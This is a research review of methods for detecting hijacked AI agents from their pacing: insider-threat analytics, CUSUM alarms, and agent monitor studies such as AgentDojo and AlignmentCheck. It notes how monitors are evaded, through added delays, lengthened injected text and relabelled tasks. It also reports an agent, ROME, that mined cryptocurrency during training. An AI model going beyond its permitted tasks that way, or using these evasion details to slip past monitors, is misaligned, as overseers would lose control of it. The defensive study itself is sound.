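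Part of Sommer and Paxson's answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things like those it has seen than at recognising something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector typically learns only from normal traffic and must treat whatever doesn't fit as suspect, which makes sense only if the training data covers everything normal. Network traffic varies far too much for that, especially over short periods. Mistakes also take longer to deal with than in many other uses of machine learning. A bad product recommendation wastes a second of somebody's time, but an analyst may need hours to dismiss a false alarm, and few of the alarms are real attacks. An analyst who learns that traffic is unusual still has to find out whether it is harmful, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap, and Berkeley's stepping stones are a clear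 example of it.

They also criticised researchers for often testing their detectors on old or simulated traffic. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* shows how simulated and real data can differ, though its method uses more than timing. On simulated attacks from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, 98.33% of its detections were correct and it missed 6.25% of the attacks. Two months of logs from a real company were harder to analyse because they filled 38 terabytes, the machines' addresses kept changing, and nobody had a list of the true infections to check against.

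Recent tests that move a detector from one network to another mostly support the critique. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) trained a standard classifier on flow records. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.997 out of 1 within one network but fell to 0.05 on another, where the classifier missed about 97% of attacks.

One suspected cause was a counter called time-to-live, which partly depends on the sender's operating system. The people who built one of the datasets had generated attacks and normal traffic on different machines, so a classifier could do very well just by recognising the machine. Removing the counter wasn't enough, and removing the packet sizes as well made the results slightly worse. The score on the second network recovered, to 0.81, only after Atif and Ali removed three more features. The score on the home network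 hardly changed throughout, so nobody testing only there would have noticed the problem.

Coarser measurements don't necessarily help either. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) replaced exact port numbers, which indicate the service a connection uses, with four broad categories. Their models then relied on these categories, and the most influential one was 96 times as common in attacks on the training network as in attacks on one new network, and 435 times as common as in attacks on the other. Sorting an agent's latencies into "fast" and "slow" could still produce a detector that mostly recognises one company's servers.

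It is less clear whether timing features in particular still work on a new network. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang (2026), in *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection*, compared the features produced by three traffic-analysis tools on four datasets from networks of connected devices. Accuracy typically fell to around 0.5 on a new network, often because the models flagged harmless traffic as attacks. With one tool, connection duration mattered slightly less on new networks than on the original network, while the state in which a connection ended mattered more. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang suggest timing may be more specific to each network. That is plausible, but their evidence is weak because they didn't test timing on its own, and the slight change in its importance came from models that were failing anyway.

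### From networks to agents

Beacon detection looks for machine-like regularity in activity that would be expected to come from a person. An uncompromised AI agent also has machine-like timing. It issues commands faster than anyone could type them, and it may check a long build every thirty seconds or open a mailbox every hour. A periodicity test would correctly flag both checks as regular, but that wouldn't help detect a compromise. For agents, human-like timing may even be the warning sign. Long, uneven pauses between commands could mean that a person is steering a session that is supposed to run unattended, though they mean nothing in a session with a developer present.

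Looking for a causal link between two streams seems more promising, because it doesn't depend on agents being slower or less regular than machines. The team behind ROME, a coding agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, traced the mining to the agent by matching firewall timestamps to its tool calls. A defender could run this kind of comparison continuously, looking for network connections that repeatedly open just after an agent's calls, or for calls that repeatedly follow messages from an unknown source. Zhang and Paxson's results suggest that a few coincidences in a row could be strong evidence of a link, at least when the pauses are irregular, though an attacker can weaken the match by adding delays. Zhang and Paxson recorded both connections at a single point, however, whereas an agent's log and a firewall's log come from different clocks, which the defender would first have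 to align.

An agent that hands work to subagents creates legitimate linked streams all day, as Berkeley's users did. A defender would therefore need a record of which agents are allowed to control which others before inferring much from an unexpected link.

Detectors also seem to need local baselines. When Hakim and colleagues gave their models a small labelled sample from the new network, some models recovered much better than others. A company that deploys agents can easily collect local examples of normal pacing, but local examples of hijacked agents are much harder to get. The company could therefore adjust a detector to raise fewer false alarms without knowing how many real attacks it would then miss.

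## What have changes in work rhythm revealed about disloyal employees?

A disloyal employee has a valid password and good reasons to be on the network, so there may be no break-in to detect. Companies look instead for changes in how employees use the access they already have, an approach known as user and entity behaviour analytics. ("Entities" are things other than people, such as servers.)

### From a log to an analyst's queue

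The software turns logs into features, such as when someone logs on, how many files they copy and how fast they open documents. It then compares each feature with the employee's own past and with people in similar jobs. Suppose an engineer usually copies 10 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and one day copies 40. That is six standard deviations above the engineer's own average. But if the rest of the team averaged 35 that day, with a standard deviation of 10, the engineer is only half a standard deviation above them, and the team probably had a deadline.

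Next, the software combines the deviations into a risk score and puts the highest scores in a queue for analysts, who have time for only so many. Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, used a neural network that gives an expected value $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each of a day's counts $x_i$. Up to a constant, the part of the score that comes from these counts is

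$$a = \sum_i \left( \frac{(x_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right)$$

The score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the day's counts, so less likely days score higher. Because the score is a sum, an analyst can see which counts raised it, such as an unusual number of files copied to a removable drive between midnight and 6 a.m.

### The CERT dataset

Few companies will publish records of their staff, so most researchers test their detectors on synthetic logs from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Glasser and Lindauer describe in *Bridging the Gap* how they made the data for a US defence research programme. A simulator produced about 500 days of records such as logons, emails, web visits and file operations for an imaginary organisation. Each simulated employee had relationships, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction that could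 change. The team then added a few malicious insiders, whose stories it developed with counter-intelligence experts.

There are several releases. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release 4.2 has 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities. Only 7,316 of these, about one in 4,500, are part of an attack, and 70 employees carry them out. Release 5.2 has 2,000 employees and 99 insiders, whom Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, divide as follows:

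| Scenario in release 5.2 | Insiders | Median length of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Taking data out by USB drive and a leak site | 29 | 6.0 days |
| Theft of intellectual property by a departing employee | 30 | 55.3 days |
| IT sabotage with a keylogger | 10 | 1.4 days |
| Misuse of credentials and sending data out by email | 30 | 74.8 days |

The simulator's design limits what its data can show about work rhythm. In one scenario that Glasser and Lindauer describe, layoffs lower an employee's job satisfaction, and the employee becomes less punctual and then uploads company documents to Dropbox. A rule in the simulator links dissatisfaction to lateness, so if a detector catches this insider through irregular logon times, that isn't evidence that real thieves come in late. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the settings "largely ad hoc", and they warn that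 the data can't confirm theories about how real insiders behave.

The data are also tidier than real logs and rather old. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that they contain no chat threads or pull requests and cover a narrow range of behaviour.

### Recall on a daily budget

Tuor and colleagues tested their system on release 6.2, which has 4,000 employees. They summarised each employee's weekday as 408 counts, many of them specific to a part of the day. The last 98 days served as the test and contained just 20 employee-days of insider activity. With a budget of 250 employee-days for analysts to investigate each day, the best system caught 90% of them. With a budget of 425 it caught them all, as did a much simpler standard method. (These figures assume that an analyst recognises every real case in the queue.)

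Limiting analysts to 250 investigations each weekday cuts their reading by 93.5%. Over roughly 70 weekdays, that is still 17,500 investigations, which would find 18 employee-days of insider activity, or about one per thousand investigations.

The system also probably wasn't detecting changes in anyone's rhythm. A version of the network that scored every day on its own performed as well as one with a memory of each employee's earlier days. Both did worse when they had to predict a day's counts from the days before. The best models therefore seem to have found days with an odd mix of activities, whether or not the employee had departed from habit. Tuor and colleagues suspect that the CERT data contain too few multi-day patterns for a memory to help, and expect it to be more useful on real logs.

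A more recent detector, in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), used email, sequences of events and other behaviour to find 81% of the insiders in release 4.2 of the CERT data, with a precision of 58%. The precision was that high largely because 7% of the staff in the simulated company are insiders. The paper also wrongly describes the CERT data as coming from a real enterprise.

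### Real thieves and a real company

CERT also collects real cases from court records and news reports. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) reports that over half of 48 insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. The paper recommends that companies look more closely at the recent activity of anyone who resigns.

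To work out how far back to look, they took the 26 cases with exact dates for both the last theft and the departure, and fitted a geometric distribution. Under this distribution, the chance that the last theft falls within $n$ days of leaving is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n, \qquad p = 0.0205$$

For 60 days this gives about 71%, and their simulation gave 70%. But a standard test rejected the curve's fit to the real dates (p = 0.017), so the 70% is a rough guide at best. The cases also all ended up in US courts, and there is no comparison group of honest employees who left, many of whom presumably copy files too, if only to hand over their work.

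Thefts cluster around resignations, so a company can use resignation dates from the personnel department to decide when to look. But this clustering is not a change of pace. A change in the logs still has to distinguish the thieves from other departing employees.

*Validating an insider threat detection system*, by Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues, reports a rare test of a detector on real logs that included a malicious insider's activity. A multinational technology company with 16,000 employees ran the software on its file-access records from September and October 2014, a period in which it knew one employee had acted maliciously. The software compared each person with their own past behavior and with others in the same role, and raised separate alerts for different anomalies, such as unusual hours or unusual numbers of files.

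The software raised 129,797 alerts about 4,129 people, a quarter of the workforce. The insider's alerts were only of medium severity, and an analyst starting with the most severe would have had to review 42,420 others first. The insider stood out for the variety of alerts, setting off all twelve kinds on 29 September. Nobody else set off so many kinds in such a short time. The unusual-hours alert appeared on every day the software flagged this person, and on 30 September it was the only one.

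This result is encouraging for the use of timing as a warning sign, but it is one case, and the team already knew there was an insider when they found the pattern. The company released detailed alerts only for the insider, so it is unclear how often honest employees set off the unusual-hours alert. They may have done so often, since Agrafiotis and colleagues attribute the large number of people flagged to shifting working hours in a multinational.

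Many other innocent events change a person's rhythm. Agrafiotis and colleagues mention research departments, where hours, emails and file use can all change radically over a project. A promotion would have a similar effect, as would two weeks of illness followed by a backlog. Comparing a person with colleagues can show that a change came from a shared deadline, but it makes someone who was ill look even more unusual.

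### Timing or content?

*Insider Threat Detection via Hierarchical Neural Temporal Point Processes* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reports something close to an ablation, which removes one kind of information, such as timing, from a detector to see how much worse it gets. On two datasets, a model that used both the times and the types of employees' activities outperformed models that used only one of the two. Adding timing therefore helped, but timing alone, which is roughly what a pacing monitor would use, did worse than the two together.

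Beadles and Cain instead split each employee's record into whether each kind of activity occurred in a given hour or two, and how much of it there was. They then searched for the weighting of the two that detected attacks best. For the shorter attacks, nearly all the weight went to whether the activity occurred. The amount helped only in attacks that lasted for weeks or months, and even then it usually got less weight.

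The amount is closer than occurrence to an agent's action rate, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch a brief hijack by its rate. Occurrence combines timing with content because it includes the kind of activity that took place. The result calls for some caution, because Beadles and Cain chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, and their main tests included only the records of people who were insiders at some point. When they added a little ordinary activity from other employees, their main score for short attacks, which is roughly precision averaged over levels of recall, fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Choices like these are common in the field. *Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats* criticises several earlier studies for selective metrics and for reusing a dataset whose answers the researchers already knew.

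Google's detector, Facade, makes almost no use of timing. It compares the people who usually open a document with the people an employee works with, judging by meetings, code reviews and the management structure (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024, *Facade*). An engineer who opens a file that only the finance team uses gets a high suspicion score, regardless of when or how fast they work.

In one test, fifteen Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own areas of work. The detector, Facade, found three or four of them in a company of more than 100,000 people, with a limit of ten audits a day. The test favored Facade because the volunteers were told to stray from their normal work, and Facade can't catch someone who steals the files they use every day. But it is the most realistic test of the group, and Facade found these volunteers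 without any information about pace.

Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately left out volume. They argue that it catches only blatant thefts, such as mass copying, after they happen, and misses the theft of a single chip design. A hijack that consists of one email to the wrong address poses the same problem for a pacing monitor.

### How far is an agent like an employee?

Google built Facade to detect both employees who abuse their access and outsiders who trick or impersonate employees. These threats roughly correspond to goal change and hijacking in an AI agent. In both cases the login succeeds and the permissions are in order, so defenders have to rely mostly on behaviour.

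The analogy is weaker for baselines. Agrafiotis and colleagues gave their software seven days of history in an early run, whereas the median coding session in the TraceLab logs lasts about five minutes. An individual agent rarely runs long enough to form habits. Its operator could instead keep a baseline for each combination of model, tools and type of task, but an update can change all the agents that baseline covers at once and make it obsolete.

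Agents also have no working day. Unusual hours were the most persistent sign of the one real insider, but they mean little for an agent that runs scheduled jobs all night. A coding agent does work its developer's hours, so a session at 3 a.m. might still suggest that somebody has stolen the developer's account. People also have motives for changing their rhythm that an agent may not share, such as waiting until colleagues have gone home. Agents don't resign either, and the nearest equivalent for a hijack may be the moment when an agent opens a web page or an email from outside. An operator could watch the agent more closely for a while after that.

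Operators can compare an AI agent with more similar peers than an employer can find for an employee. Two engineers on the same team differ in experience, duties and health, but an operator can run twenty copies of the same model with the same tools on the same task. If the copies share servers, heavy load should slow them all. It is then harder to explain away one copy making three times as many calls as each of the others, although identical runs still vary by chance.

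But copies can also go wrong together. Facade discards a suspicious event if several people with similar colleagues do much the same thing at about the same time, because they probably share a business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this safe because they assume that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. With agents, a single instruction planted in a document that all twenty copies read could hijack them all, and a faulty update could change all their goals at once. The copies would still match one another, so comparing them would reveal nothing unusual.

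## How can a real change of pace be told from ordinary variation?

A fixed threshold, such as 125 tool calls in a session, can catch an agent stuck in a loop. But it also flags many healthy sessions and misses any increase that stays below the threshold, however long it lasts. Amazon Web Services gives its customers the same warning, and its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on an agent's behaviour, then looking for departures from it.

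### A robust score

One extreme session can distort both the mean and the standard deviation, which makes standard deviations from the mean an unreliable measure of a departure. Suppose a nightly agent made 18, 20, 22, 25, 25, 28, 31, 36 and 400 tool calls in its last nine runs, and it made the 400 because a build kept failing. The mean is 67 and the standard deviation is 125. A run of 100 calls is four times the median of 25 but only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean.

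A robust score on the logarithm avoids this:

$$z = \frac{\ln x - m}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Here $x$ is the new count or delay, and $m$ is the median of the logarithms of the baseline values. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those logarithms from $m$. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the logarithms follow a bell curve. In the example the MAD is 0.215, so a run of 100 calls scores 4.3. That score would be the same if the failed build had taken 4,000 calls instead of 400.

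Zero has no logarithm, so analysts usually add one to every count before computing the score. If more than half the baseline values are identical, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. This can easily happen with tool calls per step.

### Comparing like with like

A score of 4.3 means little if the baseline runs were small fixes and the new one rewrote half the program. The operator can instead predict the count from what is known about the task:

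$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{effort}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected count, $\beta_0$ sets the starting level, and the other terms adjust for task type, model version and reasoning-effort setting. If small fixes take 10 calls, large rewrites take three times as many and high effort adds 50%, a high-effort rewrite should take 45 calls. A run with 100 calls then has about twice the expected number.

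Public health agencies do much the same when they look for outbreaks. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describes a model of German *Campylobacter* infections that adjusts for humidity and for the weeks around New Year, when reporting habits change. In simulations in *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data*, adjusting the charts for known risk factors kept false alarms at the intended rate, which was exceeded without the adjustment.

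The labels should come from a source the agent can't alter. If a hijacked agent can relabel its task as a rewrite or raise its own effort setting, the equation will predict the extra calls, and they won't be flagged as unusual.

A new model version may need a new baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes a monitor for agents' reasoning, would suspend an agent whenever its supplier releases a new model and reinstate it only after building a new baseline. Suspension would be very disruptive for an agent in daily use. Running the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks would probably give a pacing monitor a new baseline without stopping work.

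### Adding up small excesses

All of these methods test one observation at a time. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, uses a running total instead. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean recommend it for small, persistent shifts, because methods that use only the current observation discard useful recent history.

For counts, the recursion is

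$$S(t) = \max\big(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - k\big), \qquad k = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{\ln(r_1/r_0)}$$

where

- $x(t)$ is the number of tool calls in time window $t$,
- $S(t)$ is the running sum after that window, starting from $S(0) = 0$,
- $r_0$ is the normal average per window,
- $r_1$ is the higher average that the operator wants to detect, and
- $k$ is the allowance subtracted each time, which always lies between $r_0$ and $r_1$.

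The alarm goes off when the sum $S(t)$ exceeds a limit $h$. While the agent behaves normally, the typical count is below $k$, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the agent's pace rises to $r_1$, the typical count is above $k$ and the sum climbs toward $h$.

Suppose an agent normally makes 10 calls every five minutes, and the operator wants to notice a rise to 15. Then $k = 5/\ln 1.5$, or about 12.3, and after the rise the sum grows by about 2.7 per window on average. With a limit of 20, the alarm should come after 7 or 8 windows. Here is one invented run, starting when the rate changes:

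| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 13 | 17 | 15 | 16 | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 18.7 | 21.3 |

The sum crosses the limit in the eighth window, within 40 minutes of the change, although no single window looks alarming. If calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, their counts follow a Poisson distribution, and a healthy agent would make 15 or more calls in about one window in twelve.

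But by the time of the alarm, the agent has made about 40 more calls than normal. A hijack that adds five calls would raise one window from 10 to 15 and the sum by 2.7, after which the sum would drift back to zero. Shorter windows wouldn't help much, since the test needs extra calls as evidence and there are only five. CUSUM is therefore suited to long-running agents and lasting changes, such as a second project running alongside the first. (It also tends to miss a lasting rise that stays below $k$, here 12.3 calls.)

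The recursion above detects only increases. An agent that deliberates longer or stalls makes fewer calls, and detecting this requires a second sum, which adds $k - x(t)$ at each step. For a fall from 10 calls to 5, the allowance $k$ is about 7.2.

### Delay against false alarms

Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, set the limit in the usual way. They choose a target for the average number of windows before a false alarm, called the in-control average run length, and take the smallest limit that achieves it.

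For independent Poisson counts, a standard result guarantees an average run length of at least $(r_1/r_0)^h$ windows. In the example this gives:

| Limit | Time to detect a rise to 15 | Guaranteed average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 11.5 days |
| 30 | 1 hour | 1.8 years |

(The detection times assume exactly 15 calls in every window. The real waits for a false alarm should be several times longer than the guarantee.)

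Raising the limit by 10 adds only 20 minutes of delay but multiplies the guaranteed wait before a false alarm by 58. A single-window threshold has a much worse trade-off. To raise about one false alarm in 3,400 windows, it would have to be set at 23 calls, and it would take two and a half hours on average to detect the same rise to 15. No test with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, a result that *Adaptive Resources Allocation CUSUM for Binomial Count Data Monitoring* (2022) attributes to Moustakides. But this result requires knowing the distributions both before and after the change, and for agents one seldom knows either.

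### Why bursts multiply false alarms

A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. Agents work in bursts, reading twenty files in one window and waiting for a build in the next, so their counts per window should be overdispersed, meaning that the variance is larger than the mean.

If the average stays at 10 calls per window but the variance is 40 rather than 10, false alarms can become much more common. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for overdispersed data, a healthy agent will make 23 or more calls in one window in 22, instead of one in 3,400. The single-window alarm will then go off falsely about 150 times as often. By a rough calculation, the CUSUM with a limit of 20 would raise a false alarm every few hours.

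Even mild overdispersion can produce more false alerts than a Poisson model predicts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) found up to 1.6 times the predicted number in census data where the variance was 1.22 times the mean.

One repair is to build the CUSUM on the wider distribution. If the variance is $r + r^2/\nu$, where a smaller $\nu$ means burstier counts, the allowance becomes

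$$k = \frac{\nu \,\ln\dfrac{r_1+\nu}{r_0+\nu}}{\ln\dfrac{r_1(r_0+\nu)}{r_0(r_1+\nu)}}$$

In the example, $\nu$ is 3.3 and $k$ falls only from 12.3 to 12.2. But each extra call is now much weaker evidence of a change, so the limit has to rise from 20 to 93 to keep the guarantee of 11.5 days. Detecting the rise to 15 then takes almost three hours instead of 40 minutes. The wider distribution gets rid of the false alarms, but it can't match the 40-minute detection time, which depended on assuming a steadier pace than the agent had.

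Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008), in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, tested this kind of chart on 14 years of Australian disease reports. At about one false alarm per 200 ordinary days, the best version caught 60% of 15 outbreaks in their first week, compared with 40% for the best of three widely used algorithms. Daily cases had a mean of 1.53 and a variance of 13.76 overall, but 0.26 and 0.31 outside outbreaks, so most of the overdispersion came from the outbreaks. An operator who leaves past incidents in an agent's baseline will similarly end up with limits that are too wide.

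### Setting the limit from normal logs

Negative binomial charts still usually assume that one window is independent of the next. For agents this is doubtful, since a long debugging task can keep the count high for an hour. The operator can avoid choosing a distribution by replaying old logs:

1. Collect whole sessions believed to be healthy, other than those used to estimate $r_0$.
2. Run the CUSUM over each one and note the highest value it reaches.
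3. Set the limit so that only an acceptable share of these peaks, say 1%, lie above it.

Replaying whole sessions keeps the bursts and the dependence between windows intact. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use this method on quality scores for each step of an agent's work, with an adjustment for the luck of the sample. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of healthy sessions will trigger an alarm, one needs at least

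$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

healthy sessions, and with exactly 299 the limit is the highest peak among them. This holds only if future sessions resemble the recorded ones.

Short baselines are also a problem for formula-based limits. Heidema and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 200 baseline observations for a Poisson CUSUM. But when they estimated the normal rate from a sample and did not allow for estimation error, false alarms came more often than intended in 40% to 60% of cases, regardless of sample size. Splitting the data too finely makes short baselines more likely. Five task types, three models and three effort settings make 45 combinations, which would need 9,000 observations at 200 each. The regression equation needs fewer because it shares information between combinations, but it assumes that the adjustments simply multiply.

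Baselines also go out of date, so AWS suggests weekly rolling updates for agents under active development and monthly or slower ones for stable agents. But a moving baseline eventually absorbs the change it should reveal. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove this for a simple chart whose baseline is the last $w$ observations. The chart can detect a sudden, lasting shift only within the first $w$ observations after it. From then on, the whole baseline comes from the new behaviour, and alarms are no more likely than before the shift. They show that a CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness.

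In their simulation of five agents that learned from one another, a fixed baseline had the opposite problem and repeatedly flagged ordinary learning. One compromise, which they did not test, would be to run both baselines and have a person approve each update to the fixed one.

### One agent and a whole fleet

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each making 10 calls per five minutes, or 2,000 in total. If something starts another 100 agents at the same rate, the total rises to 3,000 while every agent looks normal. Only a baseline for the whole fleet would show the extra load. A fleet baseline can also reveal a small change shared by all the agents. If each goes from 10 calls to 11, a CUSUM on any single agent is unlikely to detect it, but the total rises by 200, about 4.5 standard deviations if the counts are Poisson and independent.

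Individual baselines are still needed alongside the fleet total, because a change in one agent barely affects the total. If one agent goes from 10 calls to 15, a total of 2,000 rises by only 5, about a tenth of its standard deviation.

The two baselines also need different adjustments. The fleet baseline has to account for the number of agents on duty, the time of day, and possible correlation between agents, since they share servers and often users. Salmon and colleagues' software likewise treats infections in each German state and in the whole country as separate series.

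*Adaptive Resources Allocation CUSUM for Binomial Count Data Monitoring* describes a method from epidemiology that could be adapted to monitor individual agents. The method keeps one sum for each region and raises an alarm when the largest crosses a limit. That limit must rise with the number of sums. In the Poisson example, keeping the 11.5-day guarantee across 1,000 agents requires raising the limit from 20 to about 37, which delays detection by roughly half an hour.

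### Sequential tests on language-model agents

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that companies should monitor deployed models with change-point alarms like these. Several recent studies have applied such tests, or related detectors, to language models and agents, but none tests pacing on its own.

The closest study is Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which used 2,823 agent runs, many with deliberately injected faults. The basic monitor receives 43 numbers for each step. One is the logarithm of the latency, 32 encode the text, and others cover the model's uncertainty and the type of action. A small network predicts the next step, and a CUSUM adds up the prediction errors. The alarm limit is based on the highest totals reached in healthy runs. The monitor caught 66% to 86% of injected goal drift on four of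 the five datasets that contained any. Since the score mixes latency with text, nobody can tell from these results how much the latency contributed.

Dubey's results show how much depends on the baseline. A monitor calibrated on Qwen 2.5 and then used on Llama 3.1 for matching tasks had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's own runs, its AUROC was 0.885. The monitor also needs time to detect a fault. It caught 40 percentage points more faults than a method without memory when the run continued for nine or more steps after the fault, but only 9 points more when the run ended within three steps. In runs from another project, most failures occurred with three or fewer steps remaining. The monitor had a respectable AUROC of 0.745 on those runs, but it caught under 5% of failures with an alarm threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

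*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar failure with conversations. CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama 3 and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3. In the study's ordinary dialogues, performance started to decline at the first turn, leaving no stable opening period to use as a baseline.

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on 16 features of finished runs from two systems of cooperating agents. The best was 98% accurate on one system and 95% on the other. The numbers of tools and steps were among the most useful features, ranking above the latency features. This fits the case for preferring counts to delays, but it is partly circular. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once, so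 high counts were bound to predict the label.

Whether a monitor raises an alarm can also depend on whether it measures time in seconds or in actions. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 recorded coding runs with different artificial gaps between actions. One monitor added to a score after each error and let the score decay with a half-life of 150 seconds. The score rose past its threshold and stayed there in all 20 runs when there was no gap, but never reached it when the gaps were a minute or more, even though the errors were the same. A CUSUM updated once per action gave identical alarms at every gap.

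That stability is useful in a monitor of errors, but it also means the CUSUM did not measure pace. It can detect a change in pace only if the measurement $x(t)$ includes time, either as a delay or as a count per minute. The operator then has to exclude the time the agent spends waiting for a person. Otherwise, in the Poisson example, a ten-minute wait would subtract 24.7 from the sum and erase all the evidence gathered so far.

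## Can pacing reveal a hijacked agent?

Abbasi and colleagues have come closest to testing this. In October 2026 they tried several detectors on recorded sessions of hijacked agents. The simplest one uses ten features of each session:

- the number of tool calls
- the number of different tools, and that number divided by the number of calls
- how often the agent calls the same tool twice in a row
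- the number and share of calls to tools with names such as "send" or "delete", which suggest that the tool changes something
- the largest and average number of arguments per call
- the largest and average length of the tool results

These features are counts and lengths, so an agent would get the same score whether it made its calls in ten seconds or ten hours. The study therefore doesn't test latency or action rate. Half of the features depend on which tool the agent called, and another four depend on the number of arguments or the length of the results. A monitor that recorded only that the agent had called some tool could compute just the first feature.

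The detector is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features:

$$\ln(\text{odds of a hijack}) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which feature $i$ differs from its average. The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled sessions.

### A good score and mostly false alarms

This detector has an AUROC of 0.830 on the synthetic AgentDrift traces. Abbasi and colleagues set its alarm threshold to catch 80% of the hijacks in the training data. On 1,656 test sessions, the detector caught 79.5% of the hijacks and flagged 28.4% of the harmless sessions, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a hijack by only 2.8. If 2% of sessions contain a hijack, the detector raises 294 alarms per 1,000 sessions, and about 16 of them are real (a precision of 0.054).

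The ten features had one clear advantage over tool names, in that they carried over better to new subject areas. AgentDrift covers five areas, such as banking and email, and no tool appears in more than one. When Abbasi and colleagues trained on four areas and tested on the fifth, the ten-feature detector did about as well as before, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. The AUROC of a neural network that also used the sequence of tool names fell from at least 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.74.

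But much of the signal came from the length of the tool results. Without the two length features, the AUROC in the new subject areas drops by between 0.11 and 0.22. Average length has the largest weight, −1.861, so results one standard deviation longer than average divide the estimated odds of a hijack by 6.4. It's hard to see why a hijack should make tool results shorter. In AgentDrift, even the harmless steps of hijacked sessions have short results, which suggests a quirk of the model that wrote the traces.

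The attacker also has some control over this length, since the planted instructions are part of a tool result. When Abbasi and colleagues lengthened the planted text, the recall of a detector that combined the ten features with tool names fell from 77% to 3%. (They didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.)

### From one benchmark to another

AgentDojo is a more realistic test because its traces record agents facing real injection attempts. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless runs from five models dating from 2024 and early 2025. They also tested Meta's AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. It reads tool names and arguments but not tool results, and they did not train it on either benchmark.

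| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | Precision on AgentDrift at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.482 | 0.054 |
| Ten features and tool names | 0.879 | 0.797 | 0.473 | 0.076 |
| Ten features and tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.513 | 0.238 |
| Full text of every step | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.520 | 1.000 |
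| AlignmentCheck (no training) | 0.856 | 0.930 | – | 0.073 |

The ten-feature detector scored 0.741 on AgentDojo tasks when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, but only 0.482, no better than chance, when trained on AgentDrift. One likely reason is that hijacked runs have slightly longer results than harmless ones in AgentDojo, but shorter results in AgentDrift.

The number of tool calls alone, the study's purest measure of pacing, has a modest AUROC of 0.675 on AgentDojo. Even that score may partly reflect how one version of GPT-4o typically behaves, since that version produced 81% of the hijacked runs. When Abbasi and colleagues tested on new attacker goals instead of new user tasks, the three detectors that ignore text scored only 0.645 to 0.719.

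### What latency and content add

Pathak and colleagues included latency in their classifiers for silent failures in teams of agents, but it was less useful than the counts of steps and tools. The failures were not attacks, and they made up about two thirds of the traces in the smaller dataset, so high accuracy was easier to reach than it would be with rare hijacks.

On the larger dataset, the best classifier missed 13 of 438 failures, and a second method trained only on normal traces missed the same 13. These tended to be runs in which the agent took a short wrong path without looping or hitting an error, so its step counts and durations looked normal. An agent that sends one email for an attacker and then returns to work would probably look much the same.

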